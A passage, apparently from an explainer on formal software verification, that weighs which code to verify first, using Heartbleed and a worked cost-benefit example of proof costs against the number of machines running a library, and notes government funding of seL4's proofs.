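| Cryptographic libraries | The code matches the published standard | Other programs depend on them, and the standards are precise |

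Storage engines and compilers come later in this order. A database that loses data in a power cut can cost its owner a lot, but a thief usually gains nothing from the loss. Cryptographic code comes last in the table mainly because criminals have easier targets. Its memory errors belong in the first row, however. One of them, Heartbleed in the cryptographic library OpenSSL, exposed the private communications of millions of people. Cryptography may still be verified first because it is well suited to proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code already produces proofs about compiled cryptographic code, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

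Whether a proof is worth its cost depends heavily on how many machines run the software. Suppose proving a library correct costs $100,000, plus $20,000 a year to maintain the proof, and prevents an attack that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 per machine. The proof saves an average of $500,000 a year if the library runs on a million machines, but only $500 a year, far less than its maintenance cost, if the library runs on 1,000.

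Volunteer maintainers would receive little of that saving, so somebody else will probably have to pay for verification. Governments have done so before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and DARPA both support the work on seL4's proofs.
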